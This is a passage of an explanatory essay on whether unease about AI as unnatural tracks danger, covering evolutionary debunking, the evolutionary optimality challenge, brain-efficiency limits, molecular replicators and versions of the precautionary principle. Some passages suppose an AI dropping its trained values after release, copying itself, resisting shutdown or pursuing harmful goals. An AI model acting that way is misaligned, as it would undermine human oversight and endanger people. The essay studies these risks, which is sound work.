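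Other research shows that much opposition to AI is moral, but not that people object because AI is unnatural. According to *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a summary of the research, which also covered 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found AI more moralised than vaccines or genetically modified organisms. Someone could hold such a view because AI seems unnatural, or because they think it cheats artists or makes people lazy.

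Existing studies indicate that Americans are less willing to accept a use of AI when it strikes them as unnatural. But researchers don't yet seem to have tested whether people who find AI unnatural are more afraid of losing control of it.

### Does the unease track danger?

Unease is evidence that AI is dangerous only if people are more likely to feel it about a dangerous technology than about a harmless one. There is a reasonable case that they are. The science writer Philip Ball, whose definition Waytz and Young adapt, describes playing God as people "assuming powers beyond our station or our ability to control". The part about control is close to the worry about advanced AI. Our Sunday Visitor's *Technology results in ‘playing God’ if it denies reality* gives a Catholic version. It argues that developing powerful technology is not wrong in itself, and quotes the philosopher Joseph Vukov,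 for whom playing God means "occupying a role we cannot fill". Both definitions make the complaint partly about competence, and someone who believed that nature has no moral authority could still make it.

Novelty is also a sensible reason for caution. The new cell procedure in Waytz and Young's experiment reduced the known risks, but a participant might reasonably have suspected unknown ones. A legislature can repeal a bad sentencing rule, while a change to the body may be permanent, which could explain why novelty bothered people less in the courts. Waytz and Young did not ask about reversibility, so this explanation is untested.

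The survey by Eriksson and colleagues counts against the idea that unnaturalness tracks danger. Across the 100 items, the correlation between how unnatural something seemed and how risky it seemed was only 0.18. Nearly everyone (97%) called a romantic relationship with an AI robot unnatural, but only 62% said the same about letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, which 94% called risky. Participants seem to have judged danger separately, so their sense of the unnatural adds little to their judgements of risk, which may themselves be wrong.

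### Old instincts and new machines

Some researchers go further and argue that evolved instincts misjudge AI. They often start from what evolutionary psychologists call the smoke detector principle, by which an alarm should err toward going off if missing a real threat is much worse than reacting to a false one. Suppose running from a rustle in the grass uses 1 unit of an animal's energy, and staying near a hidden predator would lose it 100. The animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%, even when a predator is probably not there. It may then flee nearly a hundred harmless rustles for every real predator and still do better than an animal that waits to be sure.

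In *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, Bracanović (2026) applies this reasoning to AI ethicists. Our ancestors needed to notice other minds quickly, so people tend to see intentions where there are none, and chatbots and robots trigger this tendency. People are also quick to treat whatever disturbs them as a moral problem. Novelty strengthens both reactions, and academics have professional reasons to keep finding new problems. Bracanović accepts that many concerns about AI are legitimate, but thinks the field exaggerates others, much as people once panicked that portable cameras threatened privacy.

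The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Bracanović acknowledges that nobody has studied whether AI ethicists are prone to seeing minds that aren't there, but notes that "AI apocalypse" returned more Google results than "nuclear apocalypse". Those counts measure how much people write about each subject, not whether they worry too much. Showing that concern is out of proportion to the risk requires a separate estimate of the risk, which the two sides disagree about. Bracanović also says that current AI systems are not agents because they lack intentions, emotions and desires. But the basic case for AI risk requires only that systems effectively steer events towards some goal, whether or not they have emotions.

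Evolved instincts could also make people too trusting. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, notes that people apologise to chatbots and feel reassured when one seems to listen, even when they know that it has no inner life. Macrine hypothesises that the brain learned to treat fluent conversation as a sign of a living body that could be hurt and had to keep itself alive, because throughout human evolution only such bodies could hold a sustained and responsive conversation. Chatbots now produce the same sign without having such a body. If this is right, the feeling of talking to someone should grow as systems become better at conversation, whatever users believe about them, and this can be tested.

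An AI's warm voice may calm people when they should be cautious. People may also feel no alarm at dangers their ancestors never faced, such as software copying itself between computers. This mismatch between old instincts and new machines shows that people's feelings about AI are unreliable, but not whether those feelings exaggerate or understate the danger.

### Evolutionary debunking

An evolutionary debunking argument treats a belief's origin in natural selection as a reason to distrust it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. A person who believes baobab trees are native to Australia learns that someone gave them a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it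 whether or not it was true.

The premises of the evolutionary version are that natural selection shaped some of our values and that selection does not track moral truth. If both are correct, those values lose their justification. Global versions of the argument apply to all moral beliefs, while local versions apply only to particular sets, such as the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer or that members of our own species matter most.

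This argument reverses the usual appeal to nature by counting a belief's natural origin against it. It depends on whether the process that produced the belief would have produced it even if it were false, and doesn't assume that natural things are bad.

Evolutionary debunking is more effective against some forms of unease than others. It can undermine the belief that creating artificial minds is wrong because it is unnatural. If wariness of tampering with nature helped our ancestors survive whether or not tampering was wrong, their survival gives us no reason to trust that moral judgement. Beliefs about danger are harder to debunk this way, because animals that were badly wrong about predators tended to die. Selection therefore favoured roughly accurate fears, at least about things our ancestors encountered, which did not include AI.

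Both uses also assume that natural selection produced the unease, though culture may have produced much of it. Most of the experiments described above were on Americans, and Waytz and Young acknowledge that people elsewhere may see playing God differently. Even a successful debunking would only remove a reason for fear, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% on other grounds should still put it at 20% afterwards.

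### Debunking and the values of AI

Dale and Saad focus mainly on the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems act on appropriate values. If a global debunking argument succeeded, nobody would know which values those were. Local debunking arguments could change narrower judgments about which values are appropriate. Suppose developers want an AI to follow an average of everyone's preferences, but exclude digital minds because people are biased against them. If that bias existed only because of the kinds of partners our ancestors could cooperate with, excluding digital minds would no longer be justified.

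A capable AI that behaved well throughout training might also read a debunking argument after release and abandon the values its developers had given it. Hiding such arguments probably wouldn't help for long, since the AI might rediscover them or take the censorship as a sign that they were sound. Training it to accept every such argument would be worse. Dale and Saad conclude that AI should err towards changing its values too little, because a failure to update can be corrected later, while a bad update in a powerful system might be catastrophic.

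Dale and Saad suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. To test it, researchers could invent evidence that evolution alone explains the belief that premature death is bad. They would then ask the parliament to vote on killing a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without the AIs knowing that the person was imaginary. If the rules required unanimity, one vote against the killing would be enough for the parliament to pass the test. The proposal depends on inaction being safer than action, which Dale and Saad admit is not true in combat or on a motorway.

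Someone who dismisses unease about AI because evolution produced it will have trouble explaining why the same reasoning doesn't apply to the belief that human extinction would be bad. A supporter of AI succession might gladly apply it there too, and call attachment to our own species an evolved bias. But Moravec and Sutton appeal to admiration for intelligence and pride in one's children, which probably have evolutionary origins as well.

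## Why evolution has not already built it

People who dislike tampering with nature may be cautious rather than moralistic. Evolution produced eyes, immune systems and brains that people still only partly understand, and attempts to improve on them often backfire. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) builds on this observation and is probably the most careful defence of the idea that nature knows best. Bostrom and Sandberg consider human enhancements, such as drugs that improve a healthy person's memory, and ask why people have not already evolved that way if the change would be an improvement. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge.

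Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) updated the argument in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* and compared it to G. K. Chesterton's rule that someone who sees no use for a fence across a road should learn why it is there before taking it down.

### Prudence rather than morality

Bostrom and Sandberg suspect that many moral objections to enhancement began as practical worries. Someone who calls it hubris to redesign the brain may say so because nobody understands the brain well enough to do it safely. The history of medicine supports the worry. By one account, doctors did more harm than good until about 1900, and health authorities have since recommended, sometimes after large trials, drugs and diets that turned out to be harmful. Those treatments were mostly meant to repair the body or keep it healthy, and improving a body that already works should be harder.

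A prudential objection to enhancement is a prediction that the change will fail or have hidden drawbacks, so we can test it against evidence case by case. If decades of trials found no side effects from a memory pill, a person with a prudential objection would have no reason left to refuse it, but a person with a moral objection would still refuse.

### Three answers to the challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg compare evolution to a great engineer and find three places where the comparison fails. In those places, a lesser engineer might hope to do better.

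One answer is that the tradeoffs have changed. A craving for sugar and a body that stores fat helped our ancestors survive when food was scarce, but where food is always available they lead to obesity and diabetes. A treatment that reduced appetite would meet the challenge, because the reason evolution didn't reduce it no longer applies. In 2021 Bostrom and colleagues noted that efforts to develop such treatments had met with limited success, but thought a solution might be close. Drugs such as semaglutide have since helped many people lose at least a tenth of their weight.

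Another answer is value discordance, which means that natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, while people care about other things. This explains why humans never evolved a way to switch off their fertility at will, even though contraceptives are useful. But if evolution could easily have produced a trait and didn't, the trait probably would have reduced reproduction in some way, and its supporters should be able to say how and why the trait is worth that drawback. Researchers engineered mice to have better memories, and the mice were also more sensitive to pain. If nobody can identify the drawback of a memory pill, it may be a side effect that nobody has noticed yet.

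The last reason is evolutionary restrictions. No animal has diamond teeth, however useful they might be, because proteins work in water and can exert only weak chemical forces. Adding two carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about 20 times the energy that cells get from splitting a molecule of ATP, their usual fuel. Evolution can also get stuck when an intermediate step is harmful. A smaller appendix seems to become infected more easily, so selection may be unable to eliminate the organ gradually, though a surgeon can remove it in one operation. Evolution is also slow. If one person in 10,000 carries a mutation that raises reproductive success by 0.1%, the mutation needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to reach half the population.

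When one of these answers fits, the proposal may still fail for other reasons, but the fact that evolution hasn't made the change is no reason to expect failure. When people understand the biology and none of the answers fits, Bostrom and Sandberg expect the change to fail or backfire. When nobody knows why a trait is as it is, they advise great caution, though good trial results can outweigh that caution.

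The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected in 2011 that the challenge gives evolution too much credit as a designer. Bostrom and colleagues replied that the challenge is meant to find where evolution falls short, and that overrating evolution makes it harder to meet, so a proposal that meets it deserves more confidence. This is a good reply for proposals that pass, but overrating evolution also causes more safe proposals to fail, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, and people might give up those improvements.

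### Why human brains are not larger

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's body mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy, or about 400 kilocalories a day for someone who uses 2,000. A brain a quarter larger, working at the same rate, would need another 100, about as much as a banana provides. That is trivial for someone with a full refrigerator, but an ancestor who often went hungry would have had to find 5% more food every day for life.

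A larger brain would have been a greater burden on babies than on adults. A newborn's brain accounts for about 60% of its energy use, so a larger one would have needed more food from the mother. Walking upright also limits the width of the birth canal, and a bigger head would have made birth more dangerous. Anthropologists disagree about how much the pelvis matters. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that birth comes when the fetus is about to need more energy than the mother can supply. Brains could instead have grown for longer after birth, but a long, helpless childhood was far riskier on the savannah than it is today.

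Bostrom and Sandberg conclude that a treatment that modestly increased brain growth would meet the challenge, since food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can deliver babies by Caesarean section. The treatment might not improve cognitive ability much, though. Bostrom and colleagues put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.4, so size accounts for only about 16% of the variation between people. Stimulants that let people sleep less don't meet the challenge so easily, because saving energy is only one of the functions of sleep. Researchers understand the others poorly, so nobody can be sure that plentiful food has removed the reason for sleeping.

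### Would evolution have produced greater intelligence?

Someone might use evolution's record to argue against the possibility of superhuman AI:

1. If intelligence beyond the human level were possible and useful, evolution would have produced it.
2. Evolution has not produced it.
3. So it is either impossible or useless.

The first premise is false if extra intelligence was possible but had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits, and the brain's energy use suggests that it often did. "Useful" also has to mean useful for leaving descendants. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher and programmer, notes in *Brain Efficiency* that long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, the outer layer that mammals use for much of their thinking, while people have about 20 billion. Whales have no narrow human pelvis to fit through, yet they didn't develop mathematics. Being able to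 do algebra may not help an animal without hands or language have many more calves, but a company can profit from a machine that does algebra whether or not that helps anything reproduce.

Timing weakens the argument further. In evolutionary terms, people began to build computers almost as soon as they were able to. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans are therefore probably close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation. If so, the human level is little evidence of how much intelligence is possible.

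Many of the limits on brains don't apply to machines:

| Limit | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 20 watts, from food | Whatever the owner can buy, such as 100 megawatts for a large data centre |
| Size | Has to fit through the birth canal | Can fill a building |
| Signal speed | Up to about 100 metres a second | About half the speed of light |
| Materials | What cells can make in water | Silicon, copper and other materials that factories refine |
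| Passing on skills | Each child has to learn them | Copying a file |

Other limits apply to both brains and machines. Both have to get rid of heat, both need data to learn from, and neither can send a signal faster than light. How far machines could surpass people depends partly on these limits, but the size of the human brain is poor evidence about them, because other constraints stopped its growth first.

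### Is the brain close to the limits of physics?

A sceptic could say that evolution has already found a nearly optimal design for a thinking machine within the shared limits. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, claimed in 2021 that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows at its temperature. Cannell, by contrast, estimated in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size.

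If Yudkowsky is right, hardware could keep improving long after it matched the brain, and an AI that designed its own chips might advance very quickly. If Cannell is right, engineers would already have made most of the possible efficiency gains by that point, so later progress would be slower.

The limit in question comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer:

minimum energy to erase one bit = kT ln 2

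Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature the result is about 0.02 electronvolts. Cannell argues that useful computation takes much more energy. At 0.02 electronvolts, a bit comes out wrong almost half the time, and a reliable one needs up to 1 electronvolt. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, use graded signals, and multiplying two numbers that way with moderate precision takes about 6,000 electronvolts. Cannell also adds energy for every nanometre that a signal travels along a wire or nerve fibre.

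A pseudonymous critic, DaemonicSigil, replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that these energy requirements come from particular designs. A machine could in principle recover most of the energy it uses to hold a bit and lose only Landauer's minimum when it erases the bit, however reliable the bit is. The minimum for a digital version of the same multiplication is below 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which lose the energy in each bit as heat. He agreed that he should have said so more consistently, but pointed out that hardly anyone was working on the alternative.

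Even for ordinary wires, one of Cannell's limits turned out to be doubtful. A prize contest in 2023 invited technical objections, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* includes a calculation by a winner who goes by spxtr. If 1 watt of signal enters a certain 100-metre cable, 0.906 watts turns into heat along the way, and the cable can in theory carry 160 billion bits a second:

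0.906 ÷ (160 billion bits per second × 100,000 millimetres) ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre

Cannell had put the minimum at about 10 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule), more than 100 times the figure for the cable. The cable example suggests that the supposed law of physics was only a limit on particular kinds of wiring. It doesn't show how to build a better computer, because the cable is far too thick to use inside a chip or a skull. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view and described his own judgement as a layman's, became much more sceptical of that view. He still thought that many of Cannell's points about tradeoffs in brain design were sensible.

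Even if Cannell's figures were right, an efficient brain need not be the most capable one. Energy mattered to our ancestors because food was scarce, but a company with a power station faces a different tradeoff. Cannell himself attributes the brain's slowness to the need to save energy. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, roughly a million times slower than a chip's clock, and a brain running at a chip's speed would need about 10 million watts. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, another of Cannell's essays, said that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. At the human brain's efficiency, a 100-megawatt data centre could power the equivalent of 5 million human brains.

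Cannell accepts that AI can surpass people and calls it dangerous. In a follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023), he says he is arguing against the idea that AI could go from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's within days or so. Limits on efficiency are relevant to that forecast because an AI with only its original hardware couldn't expand into a factory. They are much weaker evidence about what AI could do over years, while people or machines kept building more chips.

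### Could engineered replicators outdo bacteria?

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "molecular assemblers", machines that would build things by positioning molecules precisely. He warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth. Yudkowsky has described superhuman AI inventing such machines and using them to kill everyone. One reply is that bacteria have competed for more than three billion years, so any better replicator would already exist.

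The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley doubted that assemblers were possible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters in which Smalley posed a dilemma. If an assembler used enzymes, the proteins that control reactions in cells, it would need water. It could not make anything that is unstable in water and, like living things, it could not make steel or a silicon crystal. If it worked without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

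Drexler chose the dry option, a machine whose moving parts would bring reactive molecules together at the right place and angle, without water or tiny fingers to hold each atom. He described desktop factories with conveyors and computers, which could build more factories but would contain no swarms of roaming replicators. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that probably very few reactions would work reliably.

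Both sides in effect accept that life can't make certain materials, as in Bostrom and Sandberg's example of diamond teeth. Bostrom and Sandberg use this to explain why engineers might succeed where evolution didn't, while Smalley used it to show what any enzyme-based assembler would be unable to do. Which conclusion is right depends on whether precise chemistry can work without water, and the absence of animals with diamond teeth doesn't settle that. Industry already grows diamond from hot gas, so evolution's failure to make diamond doesn't suggest that it can't be made, but the reactors used are very far from machines that copy themselves.

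Smalley seems to have overstated the need for water. Alexander Klibanov and colleagues had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water. In a 2004 letter, partly reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. The New Atlantis (2004) judged that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler's plan, but the lack of such a case does not show that the plan would work.

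The evolutionary optimality challenge also applies differently to a factory than to a free-living replicator. Drexler's factory could run on purified chemicals and electricity, which no bacterium ever had, so it isn't surprising that evolution didn't produce it. A replicator loose in a field would have to find its own energy and raw materials in competition with bacteria. Its designers would have to explain why it would do this better than organisms shaped by billions of years of selection.

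In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell argues that cells such as bacteria copy DNA and rearrange matter with close to the least possible energy, and that not even a superintelligence could improve on this much. Yudkowsky partly agrees. In the passage Cannell quotes, he says that the enzyme that makes ATP may be close to 100% efficient and is over 1.5 billion years old. He thinks brains are inefficient partly because large, complicated organs evolved much more recently.

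But a replicator can outcompete others without using energy more efficiently. In 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and dozens of other scientists warned against creating "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Such bacteria might grow no faster than natural ones, but many of the viruses, predators and immune defences that keep bacteria in check would probably not recognise them. Evolution is unlikely to have produced them because a cell would have to reverse nearly all its molecules at once, and a half-reversed cell would die. This is the same kind of trap as the shrinking appendix. Cannell also accepts that AI could kill many people with an engineered virus, though he expects it would be hard to kill everyone that way.

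### What the challenge can judge

The evolutionary optimality challenge tests changes to something that already evolved. Bostrom and Sandberg apply it only to the human body and mind, where it could be useful if AI systems start to propose new drugs or edits to human genes. Chesterton's fence stood for laws and institutions, where it also makes sense to ask why something exists before changing it. Suppose an AI system at a bank proposes scrapping a rule that two people must approve every large payment. If the rule exists because paper records used to go missing, it may be safe to drop, but if it prevents theft, removing it could be expensive. The challenge is stronger in biology, because few institutions have been through anything like thousands of generations of selection.

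The challenge also matters less as knowledge grows. Bostrom and colleagues say that someone who completely understood the relevant biology wouldn't need it. A superhuman AI might come close to that understanding, but the people deciding whether to accept its proposals would not. They could still ask the AI why evolution hadn't already made a proposed change, and check the answer.

A change can pass the test and still be bad for people, because the result depends on whose values define an improvement. A drug that made people obey strangers would easily pass if the person applying the test wanted obedience. Such obedience would have badly harmed our ancestors, so it is unsurprising that they didn't evolve it. An AI with bad goals could use the challenge to find changes that serve those goals.

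The challenge also can't be used to predict an AI's goals, because it is about why selection left a living thing as it is, and an AI's goals would come mainly from its training. Contraception shows that evolved creatures can want things that don't serve reproduction, but whether AI systems will depart from their training goals in a similar way depends on how training works.

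## Precaution and nature's safety record

Nature can also serve as a record of what has already been tried without disaster. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) used that record to argue for severe limits on genetically modified crops. Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a former trader who writes about rare disasters, and Rupert Read is a philosopher. They say that they respect nature for "the extent of its experimentation", and they don't assume that natural things are good or well designed. People can apply much of this track-record argument to AI.

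### Local failures and global ones

A mutation in the wild starts in a single plant. If it is harmful, that plant dies or leaves few offspring, and the damage stays local. A mutation that does spread takes many generations, during which it is exposed to different soils, pests and weather. Taleb and colleagues think traditional farming works similarly, because breeders change crops gradually and farmers drop varieties that turn out badly. A company that puts a fish gene into a tomato skips this process. If the new plant has a hidden flaw, it may be growing on several continents before anyone notices.

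Statisticians would call this the difference between thin and fat tails. Body weight has thin tails because nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so one more person hardly changes a crowd's total weight. Wealth has fat tails because one person can own more than the poorest two billion people. Taleb and colleagues argue that natural harms have thin tails at the scale of the planet, apart from rare mass extinctions, because oceans, mountains and distance stop most of them from spreading. In tightly connected human systems, such as the banks in 2008, a single failure can do more harm than all the others combined.

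They would therefore apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a few nuclear power stations, because an accident would be regional and engineers have studied the risks for decades. They would also exempt vaccines from the precautionary principle, but not genetically modified crops, because these could cross with wild plants and nobody could then separate them.

For crops, the contrast between evolved and engineered is weaker than it looks. The potatoes that failed in Ireland in the 1840s came from traditional breeding, but they were so alike that one disease destroyed them across the country. Taleb and colleagues cite the famine as a warning against planting a single crop everywhere, and it suggests that the number of identical copies can matter more than how people made the first one. Maize barely survives without farmers, so a flawed variety could ruin harvests but would be unlikely to spread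 widely in the wild. Taleb and colleagues think it is enough to show that harm could spread everywhere, without saying what the harm would be. This makes their test easy to apply to new technologies, including harmless ones.

### The ruin problem

By "ruin", Taleb and colleagues mean a loss that rules out any recovery. A gambler who has lost everything can't play on, and an extinct species doesn't come back. If an activity has a probability p of causing ruin each time, and people do it n times, then:

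probability of surviving = (1 − p)^n

If the risk of ruin is 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and for 5,000 years it is below 1%. Anyone who accepts the risk this year because it is small has the same reason to accept it next year, and people who keep accepting it will almost certainly be ruined eventually.

Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". That follows only if the risk stays roughly constant. If it starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every year, the chance of surviving forever is about 99.8%. Whether their conclusion applies to AI therefore depends largely on whether the danger recurs. People might face it mainly once, when they first build systems more capable than themselves, and then learn to control such systems. But if every new generation of systems brings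 another chance of losing control, their conclusion applies in full.

Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm from ruin as infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is infinite, so no ordinary benefit could justify the risk. But if every available option carries some chance of ruin, the calculation gives the same result for a chance of one in a billion as for one in two. A sensible repair is to compare the probabilities of ruin directly and prefer the option with the lowest. The University of East Anglia's *Are some risks just too big to take?*, which sets out Read's view, similarly limits the ban on potentially ruinous actions to cases where people have an alternative that doesn't expose them to ruin.

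### Applying the argument to AI

Taleb and colleagues do not discuss AI in their 2014 paper, but AI has some of the features they worry about. Millions of people use copies of the same model, so a flaw in one copy is present in all of them, as with the Irish potatoes. Unlike a crop, a capable system might also deliberately copy itself or resist being switched off. However, a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, unless it has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it.

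Taleb and colleagues also distrust complicated remedies. They argue that adding something new to prevent a disaster often creates other dangers, and that removing the source is usually safer. For AI, that would favour not building a risky system over building a second one to guard against it.

The philosopher Huw Price applies a milder form of precaution to AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial airlines have roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the whole species. Dismissing the danger therefore requires much stronger evidence than investigating it.

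This reasoning seems open to abuse, since anyone could demand attention by describing a large enough disaster, however improbable. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". Price replies that it doesn't arise here, because the probabilities that AI experts give for catastrophe are far from tiny. That is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but what anyone should do about it depends partly on which version of the precautionary principle they accept.

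### From the Rio Declaration to a ban

The best-known version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". This version is weak because it removes one excuse for inaction without requiring any particular action, and the measures still have to be worth their cost.

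Other versions of the precautionary principle go much further. Environmentalists at a 1998 meeting issued the Wingspread Declaration, which placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. In *Precautions & nature* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counted at least twenty incompatible definitions of the principle. His earlier *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002) borrows a division into four types from another legal scholar, Richard Stewart. The right-hand column here illustrates what each type might mean for AI.

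| Version | Rule | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty doesn't rule out regulation | A government requires safety tests before anyone has proved that AI could escape control |
| Margin of safety | Stay below the level at which people have found or predicted harm | Developers stop well short of abilities that tests have linked to dangerous behaviour |
| Best available technology | Use the best protection unless the risk is shown to be negligible | Developers adopt the strongest known security and monitoring |
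| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless its supporters show that the risk is negligible | Nobody trains a more capable system until its developer has shown that it is safe |

Taleb and colleagues defend something close to the prohibitory version, but only for risks of worldwide ruin. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) start from a formulation closer to Rio's. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and that together with the human right to life it obliges governments to regulate AI because of the possible risk of extinction. Lawyers still disagree about what the principle legally requires, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. Even if they are right that governments must act, that doesn't settle whether to require tests or impose a ban.

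### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle as a truism, though a useful one when companies demand proof of harm before they will accept any rules. He objects that the strong versions give no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A regulator who demands long trials protects patients from harmful drugs, but other patients die waiting for drugs that work. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. By the same reasoning, halting AI might prevent a catastrophe but also delay medical discoveries that would have saved lives, so a rule against every action that might cause serious harm would forbid both continuing AI development and halting it.

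Sunstein argues that strong precaution seems to tell people what to do because many of them notice only some of the risks. People mind losing what they have more than missing a gain of the same size, so they notice the dangers of a new technology more than its unrealised benefits. Many also believe that nature is essentially benign and that danger comes mainly from human interference. Sunlight is a counterexample, since it is natural and causes skin cancer.

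Taleb and colleagues reply that they rely on nature's record of avoiding ruin, and that nature need not be benign to have such a record. This reply is sound but limited. For most of history, disease and hunger killed a large share of all children but never wiped out the species. This record is evidence about the risk of extinction, but it gives no reason to expect a natural food or medicine to be good for the person who takes it.

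They also deny that benefits can balance a risk of ruin. When people said that modified crops would prevent famine, they replied that one might as well recommend Russian roulette as a way out of poverty. This argument answers Sunstein's objection when only one option threatens ruin. Delaying medicines might lead to many deaths, but humanity could recover. If stopping AI also raised the risk of extinction, perhaps by leaving people less able to stop an engineered pandemic, the distinction between ruin and ordinary harm would no longer settle which option to choose.

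Precautions about AI can conflict with each other. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses the idea that people should take steps that require little sacrifice to prevent suffering in any AI with a significant probability of being sentient. Someone worried about losing control of AI wants to be able to switch it off or retrain it at any time, while someone worried about its suffering might object to both.

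Defenders of the principle have answered by limiting when it applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only when they lack reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have unacceptable outcomes that are realistic rather than just imaginable. AI may meet the first and last conditions. The second is harder to meet, because a person with a disease that AI might help to cure cares a great deal about the gains. It is easier to meet for a short delay than for a permanent ban, though perhaps not for someone with such a disease.

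Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), answers the charge of paralysis more directly. He argues that people must apply the same standard of evidence to the dangers of an activity and the dangers of the proposed precaution. If a vague story about AI escaping control were enough to justify a ban, a vague story about the ban leading to war would be enough to rule it out. A stricter standard might exclude only one of these stories, and people could then use the principle to decide. Among precautions that pass this test, Steel prefers the least burdensome. These limits make the principle usable, but they also require people to judge how strong the evidence is on each side before applying it.

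### Can a precautionary rule be consistent?

The philosopher Martin Peterson raised a more technical objection. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), he proved two theorems showing that no version of the principle satisfies a set of reasonable requirements for decisions that could be fatal. Such conflicts can arise, for example, when a strict rule always requires choosing the option with the lower chance of catastrophe. That rule would reject a cure for malaria if the cure raised the chance by one in a trillion, but most people think that some benefits are worth some tiny increase in risk. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved further results for two plausible versions, showing how hard it is to combine the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

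Thomas Boyer-Kassem disputes Peterson's proof in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) and again in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). One objection is that several of Peterson's premises require the decision-maker to know all possible states of the world in advance. People often turn to precaution because they lack that knowledge, as with a machine more capable than any built before.

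Taleb and colleagues hold that no benefit can justify a risk of ruin, but they also treat some risks as practically zero, such as the risk that scratching one's nose will end life on Earth. They therefore need a way to decide which risks are small enough to ignore. With a new technology, people usually disagree about whether the risk is that small.

### Planning for the worst expert opinion

In 2026 the precautionary principle became part of a dispute about "evolvable AI", systems that could change by natural selection. The philosopher Maarten Boudry had argued that the danger of uncontrolled evolution is not as close as some biologists fear. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) quoted the Rio Declaration, replacing "environmental degradation" with "[the potential damage]". They argued that because human society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to address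 the risks "according to the worst possible outcomes" within the range of expert opinion.

The change of wording is reasonable, since irreversible harm matters even when it is not environmental. Müller and colleagues then ask policymakers to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, which does not follow from the Declaration. Under Rio, uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. Planning for the worst possible outcome is much closer to Gardiner's rule, but without most of its conditions.

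Under a rule based on the worst expert opinion, consulting another expert can make the worst case worse but never better, so policy could end up depending on whoever is most pessimistic. Sunstein similarly objects that worst-case planning in general diverts money and attention from well-understood dangers to poorly understood ones. The rule can also bring back the paralysis if some experts think strict controls on AI would themselves lead to disaster.

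Peterson later suggested treating precaution as a guide to what people should believe, with the requirement that they consider all expert views, not only the most prominent. Elkin (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, turns this into a rule about probabilities. If one medical expert gives a treatment a 30% chance of working and another gives it 90%, a policymaker should keep both figures in mind. Averaging them to 60% would hide the disagreement, and using only one figure would ignore the other expert.

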